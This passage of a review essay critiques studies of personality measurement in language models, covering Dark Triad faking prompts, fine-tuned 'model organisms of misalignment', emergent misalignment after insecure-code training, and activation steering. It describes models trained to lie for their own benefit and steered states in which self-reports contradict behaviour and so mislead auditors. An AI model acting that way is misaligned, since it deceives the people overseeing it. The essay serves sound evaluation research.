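The agent frameworks show how much the surrounding instructions affect scores. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o-mini alone. AutoGen ran on that same model, so the difference must come from what AutoGen adds to it.

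### Instructions to look good or bad

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) measured how far a prompt alone can move a score. They tested seven models on the Dark Triad, three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). They used about 1,000 scenarios per trait from TRAIT, the multiple-choice test by Lee and colleagues. Each scenario has two responses typical of the trait and two that are not, in random order. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chooses a typical response.

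For the baseline, the researchers told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In two "fake good" conditions, they told it either that it was applying to work at a psychological treatment centre or that a court was assessing its readiness for release. In two "fake bad" conditions, they told it either that it was applying for a leadership post that involved harming employees or that a court was choosing between punishment and treatment. They did not tell the model how to answer in any of these prompts.

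Most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell in the fake-good conditions and rose in the fake-bad ones, with larger changes in the job settings. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently. Several models already scored near zero on psychopathy at baseline, so those scores could hardly fall further.

The baseline was not entirely neutral because it promised privacy, which may encourage less flattering answers. Removing that promise could lower the scores even without a job at stake. A test with no introduction would have shown by how much. The researchers also used only one wording per condition, relying on earlier evidence that paraphrasing has little effect on TRAIT scores.

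Because each model saw the same scenarios in every condition, the researchers could compare answers item by item. If *a* is the number of items that changed from low to high and *b* the number that changed from high to low, their index of direction simplifies to

*Q* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

This index ignores answers that stayed the same. If 10 of 1,000 answers change from high to low and none change the other way, *Q* is −.91, although the score has fallen by only one percentage point. An index near −1 or +1 therefore shows that nearly all the changes went in the same direction, but the score may have changed very little.

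The researchers then repeated the fake-bad conditions with explicit instructions. In the job version, they told the model to project "a ruthless strategic profile" and to show it was ready to hurt employees. Most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. The court version, which told the model to simulate severe psychological impairment, had smaller but substantial effects.

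Popa and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to the models' sensitivity to social context. A simpler explanation is that "ruthless" and "strategic" nearly define Machiavellianism, whereas a person can be severely impaired without being manipulative or vain.

GPT-4.1's large increases exclude the 37% to 61% of its answers that were omitted or filtered, mainly in the explicit court condition. If 61% of answers are missing and 90% of the rest are high, the model gave a high-trait answer to only 35% of all the scenarios. The omitted scenarios may well have been the ones where it was least likely to play the part.

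No training took place between the conditions, so scores can shift by 70 points without any change in the model itself. A study that reports a shift of 5 or 10 points after a conversation or a story therefore has to rule out that the new text merely cued the answers.

### API answers and personal chats

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. Most people instead use a chat application, which may add hidden instructions and remember earlier conversations. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian through APIs. They then asked 15 volunteers to complete the same questionnaires and have their usual chatbot do the same, with a new chat for each questionnaire.

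Seven models were tested both through the API and in chat applications, and the API versions appeared less hostile. The researchers had expected the reverse because they assumed that chat applications have stronger safeguards. But they asked the API versions for the first answer that came to mind, and the applications for an accurate answer that matched the model's state. The applications also had memory. The difference in hostility could come from the wording, the memory, the hidden instructions or the particular users.

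Both prompts also told the model that it was a human taking a questionnaire, so neither set of answers describes the chatbot's default character. The models' own explanations often mentioned simulating a balanced, hypothetical person.

The users' answers correlated with their chatbots' answers. Across 40 scales, the correlations for individual pairs ranged from .44 to .88, and the correlation over all the pairs together was .63. Fedorinina and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots reflect the people who use them regularly.

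These correlations would probably be positive even if no chatbot had adapted to anyone. Each one compares the shapes of two profiles, and most profiles have partly similar shapes. For example, most people and most chatbots score lower on depression than on agreeableness. Suppose that every user's and every chatbot's profile correlates at .8 with a typical profile, and that their individual departures from it are unrelated. The profiles of a user and a randomly chosen chatbot would then correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, about the same as the overall figure in the study.

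The obvious control is to compare each user's scores with those of someone else's chatbot. If chatbots adapt to their users, scores should correlate more strongly in the real pairs than in the mismatched ones. The researchers have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

The anxiety questionnaires BAI and GAD-7 and the depression questionnaire BDI normally produce one total score each, so a shared profile can't create a correlation between users' and chatbots' scores. None of the three showed a significant association. But with 15 pairs, a correlation has to reach about .51 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

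A stronger design would run the same prompt on the same account with memory switched on and then off. Any difference would come from what the application had stored about the user.

### Training on Dark Triad questionnaires

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so researchers can test the model afterwards without mentioning the trait in the prompt. The model then can't copy trait words from the prompt, but it may still have learned the answers during training.

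Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on items from published questionnaires. Each example paired a statement with the answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", that gave the highest score on the trait. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 items, and the three sets together had about 140. They rewrote some items so that half the answers were "agree" and half "disagree", which kept the models from simply learning to agree.

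They tested the models on the Short Dark Triad, or SD3, a 27-item questionnaire with a five-point scale. The average changes from the untrained models were:

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

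These changes are large but not specific to the trained trait. Psychopathy scores rose most whatever the training set, and they rose more after training on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy itself. This may be partly because psychopathy started lowest, at 2.16, and had the most room to rise. The pattern looks like a general shift towards a bad character, with only slight differences between the three kinds.

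Lulla and colleagues also report effect sizes as partial η², which here is the share of the variation in scores associated with which version of the model was tested. It ranged from .52 to .68 for the SD3 scales. The comparison included "light" versions that the researchers trained on the opposite answers, so these values partly reflect the gap between the dark and light versions and overstate the gap between the dark and untrained ones. The analysis also treated repeated runs of the same model as independent, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they are.

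The light versions are still a useful control. They were trained on the same statements with equally extreme answers, but their SD3 scores fell, so fine-tuning on extreme answers doesn't by itself raise dark scores. The study lacks a neutral version, trained for instance on strong opinions about food, to show how much any training of this kind changes a model's answers.

No SD3 item appeared in the training data, which Lulla and colleagues regard as critical evidence against memorisation. This rules out word-for-word recall, but the training questionnaires measure the same three traits in much the same format. A model that has learned to agree with statements in favour of manipulation can be expected to agree with new ones.

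The other measures are less similar to the training data. In one, the model faced moral dilemmas and had to say whether to take a harmful action. In "congruent" dilemmas the harm is wrong both by moral rules and by its consequences, while in "incongruent" ones it serves a greater good. Models trained on all three datasets endorsed harm in 44.3% of the congruent dilemmas, up from 22.3%, and in 71.9% of the incongruent ones, up from 49.6%.

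The two increases are almost equal, and this affects how to interpret them. The method behind these dilemmas, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, separates concern for consequences (*U*) from aversion to causing harm (*D*):

*U* = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

*D* = share of incongruent harms rejected / (1 − *U*).

Calculated from the average percentages, *U* is .27 before training and .28 after, while *D* falls from .69 to .39. The trained models accepted harm more often, but whether the harm did any good affected their answers about as much as before. That fits a generally bad character better than the "strategic moral flexibility" that Lulla and colleagues see in the Machiavellian models. A stronger tendency to answer yes would change the scores in the same way, though the balanced training answers make that explanation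 less likely.

The models also told more lies for their own benefit (1.44 in three trials, up from 1.03). Their honesty when the truth helped someone else hardly changed (2.31 in three trials, down from 2.41). The behavioural measures therefore changed too, but all of them were one-step choices in described situations. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning made the models generally less usable, because they adapted too closely to short answers.

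The study's claim that these changes mirror human personality has weaker support. Models trained on narcissism told the most lies, and lying also predicted narcissism in a sample of 277 people. But the regression behind the human result had a cross-validated *R*² of −.09, so for people it wasn't fitted to, it predicted narcissism worse than guessing the average.

### Spread and repeatability after insecure-code training

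Researchers can also measure change without computing trait scores. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied models fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws. Such models often start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente suggest that the training also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters.

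They gave the 44 BFI items to three versions of GPT-4o: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code with the same procedure. Each version played 100 characters and answered every item ten times in each role. Two metrics summarise the answers:

- Susceptibility measures how widely the characters' average answers spread. If a monk averages 2 on an item and a salesman averages 4, they add more to it than if both average 3.
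- Robustness measures how well answers repeat. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same item.

Neither metric depends on which trait an item belongs to or on whether agreement counts for or against that trait. Reverse-scoring an item turns the monk's 2 into a 4 and the salesman's 4 into a 2, but the distance between them stays the same. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer also leaves both metrics unchanged, as long as no answer hits the end of the scale. The metrics use the questionnaire only as a set of 44 fixed questions, so it doesn't have to measure extraversion in a language model.

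| Change from the original GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | +88% | +1% |
| Robustness | −77% | −57% |

Without the secure-code control, we would blame the insecure code for the whole loss of robustness, when harmless training caused much of it. But the percentages understate the difference between the two losses. Robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation, so a fall of 77% means that the noise grew to about 4.3 times its original level (1/0.23), and a fall of 57% means that it grew to about 2.3 times. The insecure-code version was therefore almost twice as noisy as the secure-code one.

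The model's higher susceptibility came with more extreme answers. The share of answers at either end of the scale (1 or 5) rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after insecure-code training and fell slightly, to 27.1%, after secure-code training. More extreme answers can raise susceptibility even if the model is no better at telling characters apart. If a monk's 2 becomes a 1 and a salesman's 4 becomes a 5, the distance between them doubles.

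Extreme answering could also explain some of the lost robustness. A character who used to answer 3 every time may now alternate between 1 and 5. On a moral questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and item after insecure-code training, compared with 2 after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning. The two metrics may therefore reflect the same change.

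Costa and Vicente ruled out some simpler explanations. None of the four models they tested lost a detectable amount of accuracy on 228 general-knowledge questions after training on insecure code. All three versions of GPT-4o also gave 300 correct answers out of 300 when asked to look up a number in a short table, so the fine-tuned versions could still follow the answer format.

The moral questionnaire gave similar results in all four models, with susceptibility rising by 37% to 112% after insecure-code training. In a further experiment with harmful medical, financial and sports advice, it rose by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, and several of these increases were small relative to their standard errors. The researchers used gentler training settings in that experiment, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on how the training is done. Each condition had one trained model, so the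 error bars don't show how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

A last test used no questionnaire at all. Costa and Vicente gave 1,000 character descriptions to the three versions of Qwen3 and recorded the model's internal activations. They measured how many independent directions the differences between characters covered, using

participation ratio = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²,

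where each *λ* is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if it all lies in one. It was lower in the insecure-code version than in the other two, most clearly in the final layers. So the characters differed in fewer ways inside the model even as the answers moved further apart, which supports the view that higher susceptibility doesn't mean richer characters.

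### Why narrower scores are not more valid

Fine-tuning can also make scores less variable, as Han and colleagues found when they compared base models with their post-trained versions. It is tempting to read a narrower spread as better measurement, but whether it is an improvement depends on which differences have shrunk. If only the random variation between runs falls, the scores become more reliable. If the real differences between models or characters shrink too, the scores may become less useful. The usual formula for reliability shows how:

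reliability = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of error).

Suppose the true scores of several models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The reliability is .25/(.25 + .16) = .61. If fine-tuning reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.24 but also reduces that of the true scores to 0.2, the reliability falls to .04/(.04 + .058) = .41, so the scores rank the models less accurately even though each model's score is more consistent.

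Even perfectly reliable scores can be wrong. In tests by Fedorinina and colleagues, the Russian model GigaChat gave the steadiest answers of all 22 models. It also had the highest scores on the depression scales, but few people would conclude from this that it was depressed. Training every model to describe itself as calm and helpful would also narrow the range of scores, whether or not the models behaved that way.

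To tell whether a narrower spread of scores is an improvement, researchers need to test whether the differences that should exist are still there. They could have the model play the same set of characters before and after fine-tuning, and ask people to rate its replies without seeing the questionnaire scores. Fine-tuning has improved the measurement if the scores vary less but match those ratings more closely. If the match gets worse, the model is just giving more uniform answers.

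## Whether behaviour changes when scores change

If a model's agreeableness score still rises after a researcher has taken all the precautions against response bias and echoes of the prompt, the model is describing itself differently, but it may not treat people differently. Researchers can test this by applying the same manipulation once before a questionnaire and once before a task, then comparing the two changes.

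If a single disposition lies behind both, the two changes should keep the same proportion. Let *D* be the change in the disposition and *g* the strength of its effect on behaviour. Then

change in score = *D*

change in behaviour = *gD*,

and the second divided by the first is *g*, whatever caused the change. A manipulation that moves the score and leaves behaviour alone, or the reverse, is evidence that no single disposition controls both.

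### Personas for agreeableness and self-regulation

Han and colleagues ran this test on the 12 post-trained models from their earlier comparison. They made personas from trait keywords, using three prompt formats from previous research. An agreeable persona was meant to make the models more sycophantic, since agreeable people tend to give way to others, and a self-regulated persona was meant to make them turn over fewer cards in the card game.

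They then used a model's scores in a logistic regression to predict whether the persona was present. The main coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy, the behavioural measure, was 0.03, which raised the odds by only 3%, so sycophancy was little help in predicting the persona.

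The two coefficients are on different scales, because the first comes from a regression on six trait scores and the second from a regression on sycophancy alone. Because the second regression has only one predictor, its coefficient is roughly the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three prompt formats, and at least one estimate was statistically significant, so saying that sycophancy didn't change is a little too strong.

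Broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, but that explains less here than it did for unmanipulated scores. If the persona raised agreeableness by two standard deviations, and sycophancy depended on agreeableness as strongly as a human correlation of .20 implies, sycophancy should have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations. The largest estimate is close to that, but the main estimate is below 0.04.

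Results were similar for the self-regulated persona. Self-reported self-regulation predicted whether the persona was present (2.2 to 2.9), and conscientiousness predicted it better (4.2 to 4.8). Risk-taking in the card game did not predict it in any of the three formats (−0.14 to 0.20).

One explanation is that the personas changed the models' questionnaire answers without changing their dispositions. The models may have matched their answers to the adjectives in the prompt, whereas a moral dilemma contained no similar wording to match.

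### Thirty characters across separate conversations

Trait keywords give a model little detail about a character, and its actions might match its answers better with a fuller description. In their June study, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models 30 character descriptions, chosen to differ in background, occupation and personality. As each character, a model answered the questions about a specific policy in one conversation and did the task in another. Both conversations began with the same description.

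The characters made self-reports more consistent but did not similarly strengthen their link with behaviour. In 75% of the 44 combinations of model and task, answers from matching conversations correlated more strongly than when only the sampling settings and general system prompts varied, by .14 on average. On the confidence task, however, the correlation between attitude and behaviour fell from .53 to .38. On conformity it rose from −.07 to .09, still close to zero, and it hardly changed on the other two tasks. The link between self-report and behaviour weakened in the two models that had one, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and no other model gained one.

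This is weaker evidence than Han and colleagues' experiment, because nobody designed these characters to differ in caution or deference. Self-reports varied more across characters than across settings in only half of the combinations, about what we would expect if the characters made no difference to the spread. If two characters intend to play the card game in the same way, we can't learn from their play whether intentions affect behaviour. The correlations also combine two opposing policies, which can make them large or small for reasons unrelated to the characters.

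### What users notice

How a chatbot comes across in conversation is also behaviour, and it may follow a persona more closely than choices in a card game do. For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with different personality designs and had 500 users rate them. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, so the differences between them are relative changes in one model.

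The chatbots' self-reports correlated with their users' ratings at .58 for agreeableness and at only .20 to .33 for the other four traits. People's self-ratings correlate with their peers' ratings at about .55, but that figure is based on three peers per person, while these chatbots had an average of one user each. If one rater has a reliability of .40 and three raters together have a reliability of .67, the human correlation would fall to about .43 with one rater. The chatbots' correlation for agreeableness was above that figure, but those for the other four traits were below it, even though the chatbots were deliberately designed to differ, which should have made agreement easier.

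Users noticed the chatbots' designed personalities despite the low correlations. In simulated job interviews, they gave the chatbots designed to be agreeable an average of 4.20 for agreeableness, and those designed to be disagreeable 1.57. A persona prompt can therefore change how users perceive a chatbot, and for agreeableness the questionnaire scores reflect the change too. For the other traits, a difference between two chatbots' scores is a much weaker guide to what a user will notice.

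### The same change inside the model

All these experiments change the prompt, and a model may interpret the same prompt differently when filling in a questionnaire than when choosing cards. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers can therefore apply exactly the same change during a questionnaire and during a task without adding any words to the prompt.

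A direction is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the activations. To get one, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as descriptions of daring and of cautious people, and subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first. At several middle layers they then replace each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *ασv*,

where *v* is the direction scaled to length one, *σ* is how much the model's activations normally vary along it, and *α* is the dose. At a dose of 1, the activations move by one of their own standard deviations. The researchers steered each model both towards and away from risk and measured the difference in its answers.

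They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. Each model did two risk tasks. In the card game, it chose its number of cards in advance. In the balloon task, it stated how many times it would pump up a balloon, where each pump earns money but all the money is lost if the balloon bursts. The models also answered two questionnaires. The first was the BFI, which they scored against the profile of human risk-takers (high openness and extraversion, low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). The second was DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things.

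The nine ways of building a direction fall into four families:

- Task instructions (two methods): text telling the model to take or avoid risks in one particular task.
- Own choices (two methods): no contrasting descriptions at all. The researchers showed the model many versions of a task, ranked them by how far it would go in each, and contrasted the activations at the two ends of the ranking.
- Risk dispositions (three methods): descriptions of a person who seeks or avoids risks, with no mention of the tasks.
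- Big Five profiles (two methods): descriptions of a person with a risk-taker's traits, with no mention of risk.

Pushing the activations in any direction may disturb the answers, so the researchers also injected eight random directions into each model at the same layers and strength. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions, on the intended side. Like harmless revisions of a prompt, the random directions show how much an arbitrary change would do. Measuring effects in standard deviations also puts the models on a common scale, which was necessary because steering effects in the card game varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral.

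### Which directions moved which answers

The directions from descriptions of people changed the models' self-reports but not their behaviour. They passed the random-direction test in 31 of 40 cells for self-report, where a cell is one combination of method, model and questionnaire, and in none of the 40 cells for the two tasks. The directions from the models' own choices passed in all 16 cells for behaviour, but their effects on self-report stayed mostly within the random range. Only the task instructions changed both, passing in 11 of 16 cells for behaviour and 24 of 32 for self-report.

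The typical sizes, in standard deviations of the random effects, were:

| Source of the direction | Tasks | BFI | DOSPERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 42.1 | 0.9 to 4.0 | 1.3 to 5.5 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 | 33.4 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The four families rank in exactly the opposite order on the BFI and on the tasks. If all of them had changed one shared disposition, the ratio of behaviour change to self-report change would have been about the same for each. Kocielnik and colleagues report a ratio of 24.8 for the own-choice directions and between 0.05 and 0.11 for the two families based on descriptions, a more than two hundredfold difference that is hard to reconcile with a single disposition.

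The half of this result that concerns the own-choice directions is less convincing, however, because those directions may have little to do with an attitude to risk. The versions of the card game differed in the number of losing cards and in the size of the gains and losses, so a sensible player would turn over more cards in some versions. A direction that separates these versions could simply make the model respond as if the odds were better, which would be no reason for it to answer a question about skydiving differently. The own-choice directions also kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one task to the other, whereas a general taste for risk should have carried over. Their success on their own task is unsurprising, since the model's choices in that task defined them.

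The descriptive directions' failure to change behaviour is the stronger half of the evidence, because a disposition to take risks ought to affect how a model gambles. Their success on the questionnaires is partly a manipulation check, since the Big Five descriptions use the same profile as the BFI risk score, and one set of risk descriptions has a clause for each DOSPERT domain. However, a tendency to agree can't explain that success. Such a tendency could affect DOSPERT scores because DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, but it mostly cancels in the BFI risk score, which adds some traits and subtracts others, and the effects on the two questionnaires were similar.

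The average effect of the descriptive directions on behaviour stayed well within the random range even when the dose rose from 0.5 to 8. In a few cases the directions made Qwen more cautious in the card game, and at higher doses some made other models pump the balloon more. These exceptions depended on the model and the task, so they look more like side effects than signs of a weak disposition.

### Steering compared with prompting

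Steering with descriptions was still much weaker than prompting the model with the same text. Even at a dose of 8, the thrill-seeking direction had only about a fifth of its prompt's effect on self-report and 7% of the prompt's effect on behaviour. Weak steering might therefore explain the 40 failures.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore gave the models the descriptions as system prompts too. For each method they calculated

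behavioural share = *b* / (|*b*| + |*s*|),

where *b* and *s* are the changes in behaviour and self-report, both as log-odds. Equal changes give .5. The median was .51 for task instructions and .15 for descriptions of a person. They conclude that the gap doesn't depend on steering being weak.

A share of .15 means that behaviour moved about 18% as far as self-report, and it moved in the intended direction in all 12 combinations of model and description. A model playing a thrill-seeker seems to gamble slightly more. The comparison is rough, because log-odds on a card game and log-odds on a questionnaire are not the same unit, and it included no irrelevant descriptions as a control. A small effect fits the experiment by Han and colleagues better than no effect would, since their estimates for sycophancy also ranged from no change to a small change in the expected direction.

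### Risk-taking and large numbers

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they moved both self-report and behaviour. One of them begins "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", so its steering direction may represent little more than a preference for large numbers. To test this, the researchers built 12 further directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and answer format. They then removed whatever the steering direction shared with these 12 and steered again.

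The task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), and the remaining effect did not pass the random-direction test at any dose. They kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report. The own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. So the only family that had changed both outcomes did so largely through its wording.

This test may be too strict. In both tasks, taking more risk means giving a larger number, so removing the preference for large numbers may also remove part of the real policy, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would reverse the task, as a reverse-keyed item reverses a statement, for example by asking the model how many cards it would leave face down. A direction for risk would then lower the number, while a direction for large numbers would raise it.

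### Separate directions for report and action

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The directions that moved behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report. Almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this alone would mean little. But directions that moved the same outcome were much more alike, with an average cosine (ignoring sign) 0.41 higher than that between behaviour and self-report directions.

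Some of this separation could come from where the researchers read the activations. They read the own-choice directions at the moment of decision in a task, and most of the descriptive ones over neutral text. This can't explain all of it, because they also read the directions for the task instructions at the moment of decision, and those strongly changed self-report.

In a more direct test, the researchers took the directions that changed behaviour and subtracted everything they shared with the descriptive families. The task-instruction directions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and the own-choice directions kept 92%, so little of either effect depended on the shared part.

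This doesn't mean the two outcomes are independent throughout the model. Much more of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the other families' directions from the model's activations at every layer while it ran, instead of from the steering direction beforehand. The own-choice directions then kept 40% of their effect on behaviour, and the Big Five directions kept 32% of theirs on self-report. Later layers may combine information about risk from both sources, or the two outcomes may just share the mechanism for producing a number. The experiment can't clearly distinguish these explanations.

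### Opposite changes in report and action

If one direction moves only self-report and another moves only behaviour, adding them should move both, and subtracting one from the other should move self-report and behaviour in opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed own-choice directions with descriptive ones in different proportions. When both parts pointed towards risk, or both away from it, self-report and behaviour moved the same way in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report part, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Opposite movement was as easy to produce as matching movement in Qwen, and hardest to produce in Ministral.

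In one of these split states, the model rates itself as more cautious than before but takes more risks. An auditor who relied on the change in its score would be wrong about which way its behaviour had changed. These percentages record only whether each measure rose or fell, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The result also follows fairly directly from the earlier ones, because the researchers chose directions in the model's activations that each moved mainly one outcome. Producing such a state requires access to those activations and a deliberate choice of directions, and the experiment doesn't show that such states arise in ordinary training or use.

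All of this evidence comes from four small models making single choices in laboratory games, and it covers only one trait. Large commercial models might behave differently, and their developers rarely give outside researchers the access that steering requires. The balloon task gives weaker evidence than the other game because the models put only about 4% of their probability on a bare number, and the researchers had to compute the score from that 4%.

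Risk-taking is also an unusually hard case. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), which found that people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but risk tasks correlated weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. If these tasks measure risk-taking poorly in people, it is less surprising that a model's self-report doesn't match its behaviour on them. The match might be closer for a trait with better behavioural measures.

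### Evidence that both can change together

The best evidence that behaviour changes with scores is about writing. In the validation study by Serapio-García and colleagues, prompts that raised a trait score also changed the status updates that the models wrote, and users in the study by Zou and colleagues could tell agreeable chatbots from disagreeable ones. Both studies measured how the text came across. A prompt that describes a warm person gives the model fairly direct instructions on how to write, but not on whether to keep its opinion when a user disagrees or how many cards to turn over. A higher agreeableness score after a persona prompt is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's replies will sound warmer, but poor evidence about its decisions. When Wang and colleagues simulated life events, changes in BFI scores likewise hardly correlated with changes in decisions.

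Fine-tuning may connect scores and behaviour more closely than steering does. Lulla and colleagues trained models on Dark Triad questionnaires, which changed both their scores and their choices in described situations. Kocielnik and colleagues mention an effect in the opposite direction, from choices to self-description. In *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering with a direction derived from a model's own choices did not have this effect. Training adjusts the weights over many examples and may change several things at once, including how a model describes itself, while steering adds only the difference between two sets of activations.

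Neither result shows that a larger change in scores means a larger change in behaviour. Average scores and average measures of behaviour can rise together even if the models whose scores rose most are not the ones whose behaviour changed most. The link may also hold for one kind of change and not for another. If a company found that scores and behaviour changed together across several fine-tuned versions of its chatbot, it would have some reason to use the questionnaire on the next one. But it would need a new behavioural test before trusting the questionnaire after a change of system prompt.

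## What the evidence says about "no intrinsic personality"

Researchers who report changes in personality scores often add that they don't attribute a personality to the model. Fedorinina and colleagues, for example, write that their terminology "does not imply that LLMs possess enduring personality characteristics". Others go further and deny that models have a personality at all. That denial can mean at least four different things:

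| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires don't measure a model's personality | Scores follow the format and don't match behaviour | Scores match what observers see the model do |
| A default model has no stable dispositions | Its behaviour changes unpredictably between occasions | Its behaviour repeats across occasions, wordings and situations |
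| It has dispositions that human traits don't describe | Its behaviour repeats but doesn't group into the Big Five | Human traits predict its behaviour as well as categories made for models |
| It plays characters, and none is its own | Any character is as easy to bring out and maintain as any other | One character appears unprompted and persists |

A disposition here is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's traits similarly, as qualities that may appear as consistent patterns of behaviour. By this definition, a model can be sycophantic without wanting anyone's approval. It can also be more or less sycophantic, since the paper found that consistency varies with model size, fine-tuning and prompting.

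Nobody can hold all four claims at once, because a model with no stable dispositions can't have stable dispositions of an unfamiliar kind.

### Invalid answers and real tendencies

There is strong evidence that questionnaires don't measure a default model's personality. Meyer and colleagues trace most of the differences between models' answers to response bias, and they found that the choice of items can create an artificial profile. They conclude that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". That may be right about the profiles, but the models could still have dispositions. If a man describes himself as a patient driver on every questionnaire while all his passengers agree that he isn't, his answers are invalid, but he is still disposed to be impatient.

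Language models can be in the same position. In Contreras's study, people and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports hardly matched people's ratings. That agreement would be unlikely if the models had all behaved alike. However, both groups rated replies to the same 20 requests, so their agreement doesn't show that the differences would appear in other situations.

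### Choices in four settings

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of situations. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as keeping things organised, taking financial risks and yielding to pressure. Each scenario contrasts two sensible ways of acting, so a model can't just pick the respectable one. They tested models in four settings: saying what the model would do itself, advising a user about daily life, recommending a strategy for a task, and doing the task.

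The researchers calculated how often each model chose one of the two ways of acting, which gave a profile over the 20 patterns. When they split the scenarios in half, the two halves gave very similar profiles within each setting (an average correlation of .933), so the models' choices were far from random.

Liu and colleagues also describe the profiles as specific to each model, but this correlation can't show that, because it compares the 20 patterns within one model and would be just as high if every model had the same profile. They don't compare half of one model's profile with the other half of another model's. If that correlation were clearly lower, the profiles would distinguish the models.

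Profiles from different settings correlated at .76 on average, ranging from .37 to .97 across models. The two kinds of advice were most alike (.89), while what a model said it would do matched what it did in tasks less closely (.63). For a typical pattern, the share of choices varied by 23.4 percentage points across the four settings. Some of that variation is noise, because each setting has only 40 scenarios per pattern. If a model's true rate were 80% in all four settings, the observed rates would still typically range over about 13 points. The setting seems to matter, but its effect is perhaps smaller than 23.4 points.

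The models' questionnaire answers on the same 20 patterns differed from their choices in the scenarios by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, and both gaps depend on how tempting the scenarios are. The repeatability of the choices is better evidence of a disposition than either gap.

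The researchers then tried to change the models' choices by activation steering. For each pattern, they built a direction, called a behavioural mode axis, from pairs of short pieces of reasoning that explain the appeal of the two ways of acting. Averaged over seven models, steering along these axes raised the share of choices for one option from 21.3% to 82.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 9.6%. The axes came from scenarios about what the model itself would do. The difference between the two steering extremes was 79.6 points in those scenarios and still 67.4 points when the model did tasks.

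This looks very different from the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which directions built from descriptions of people changed self-reports but not gambling, possibly because Liu and colleagues built their directions from reasons for particular actions. But those reasons describe the same two ways of acting as the answer options, so steering may partly make a model more likely to choose an option that resembles the reasoning. The transfer between settings suggests that related choices share something inside the model, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency was before steering.

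### Individual differences in word ratings

A stronger test of whether models differ has to separate each model's individual responses from its general habits of answering, as Kriegmair and Wulff did in their study of word ratings. They describe each of the 74.9 million ratings as

*y* = *μ* + *τ* + *β* + *ι* + *ε*.

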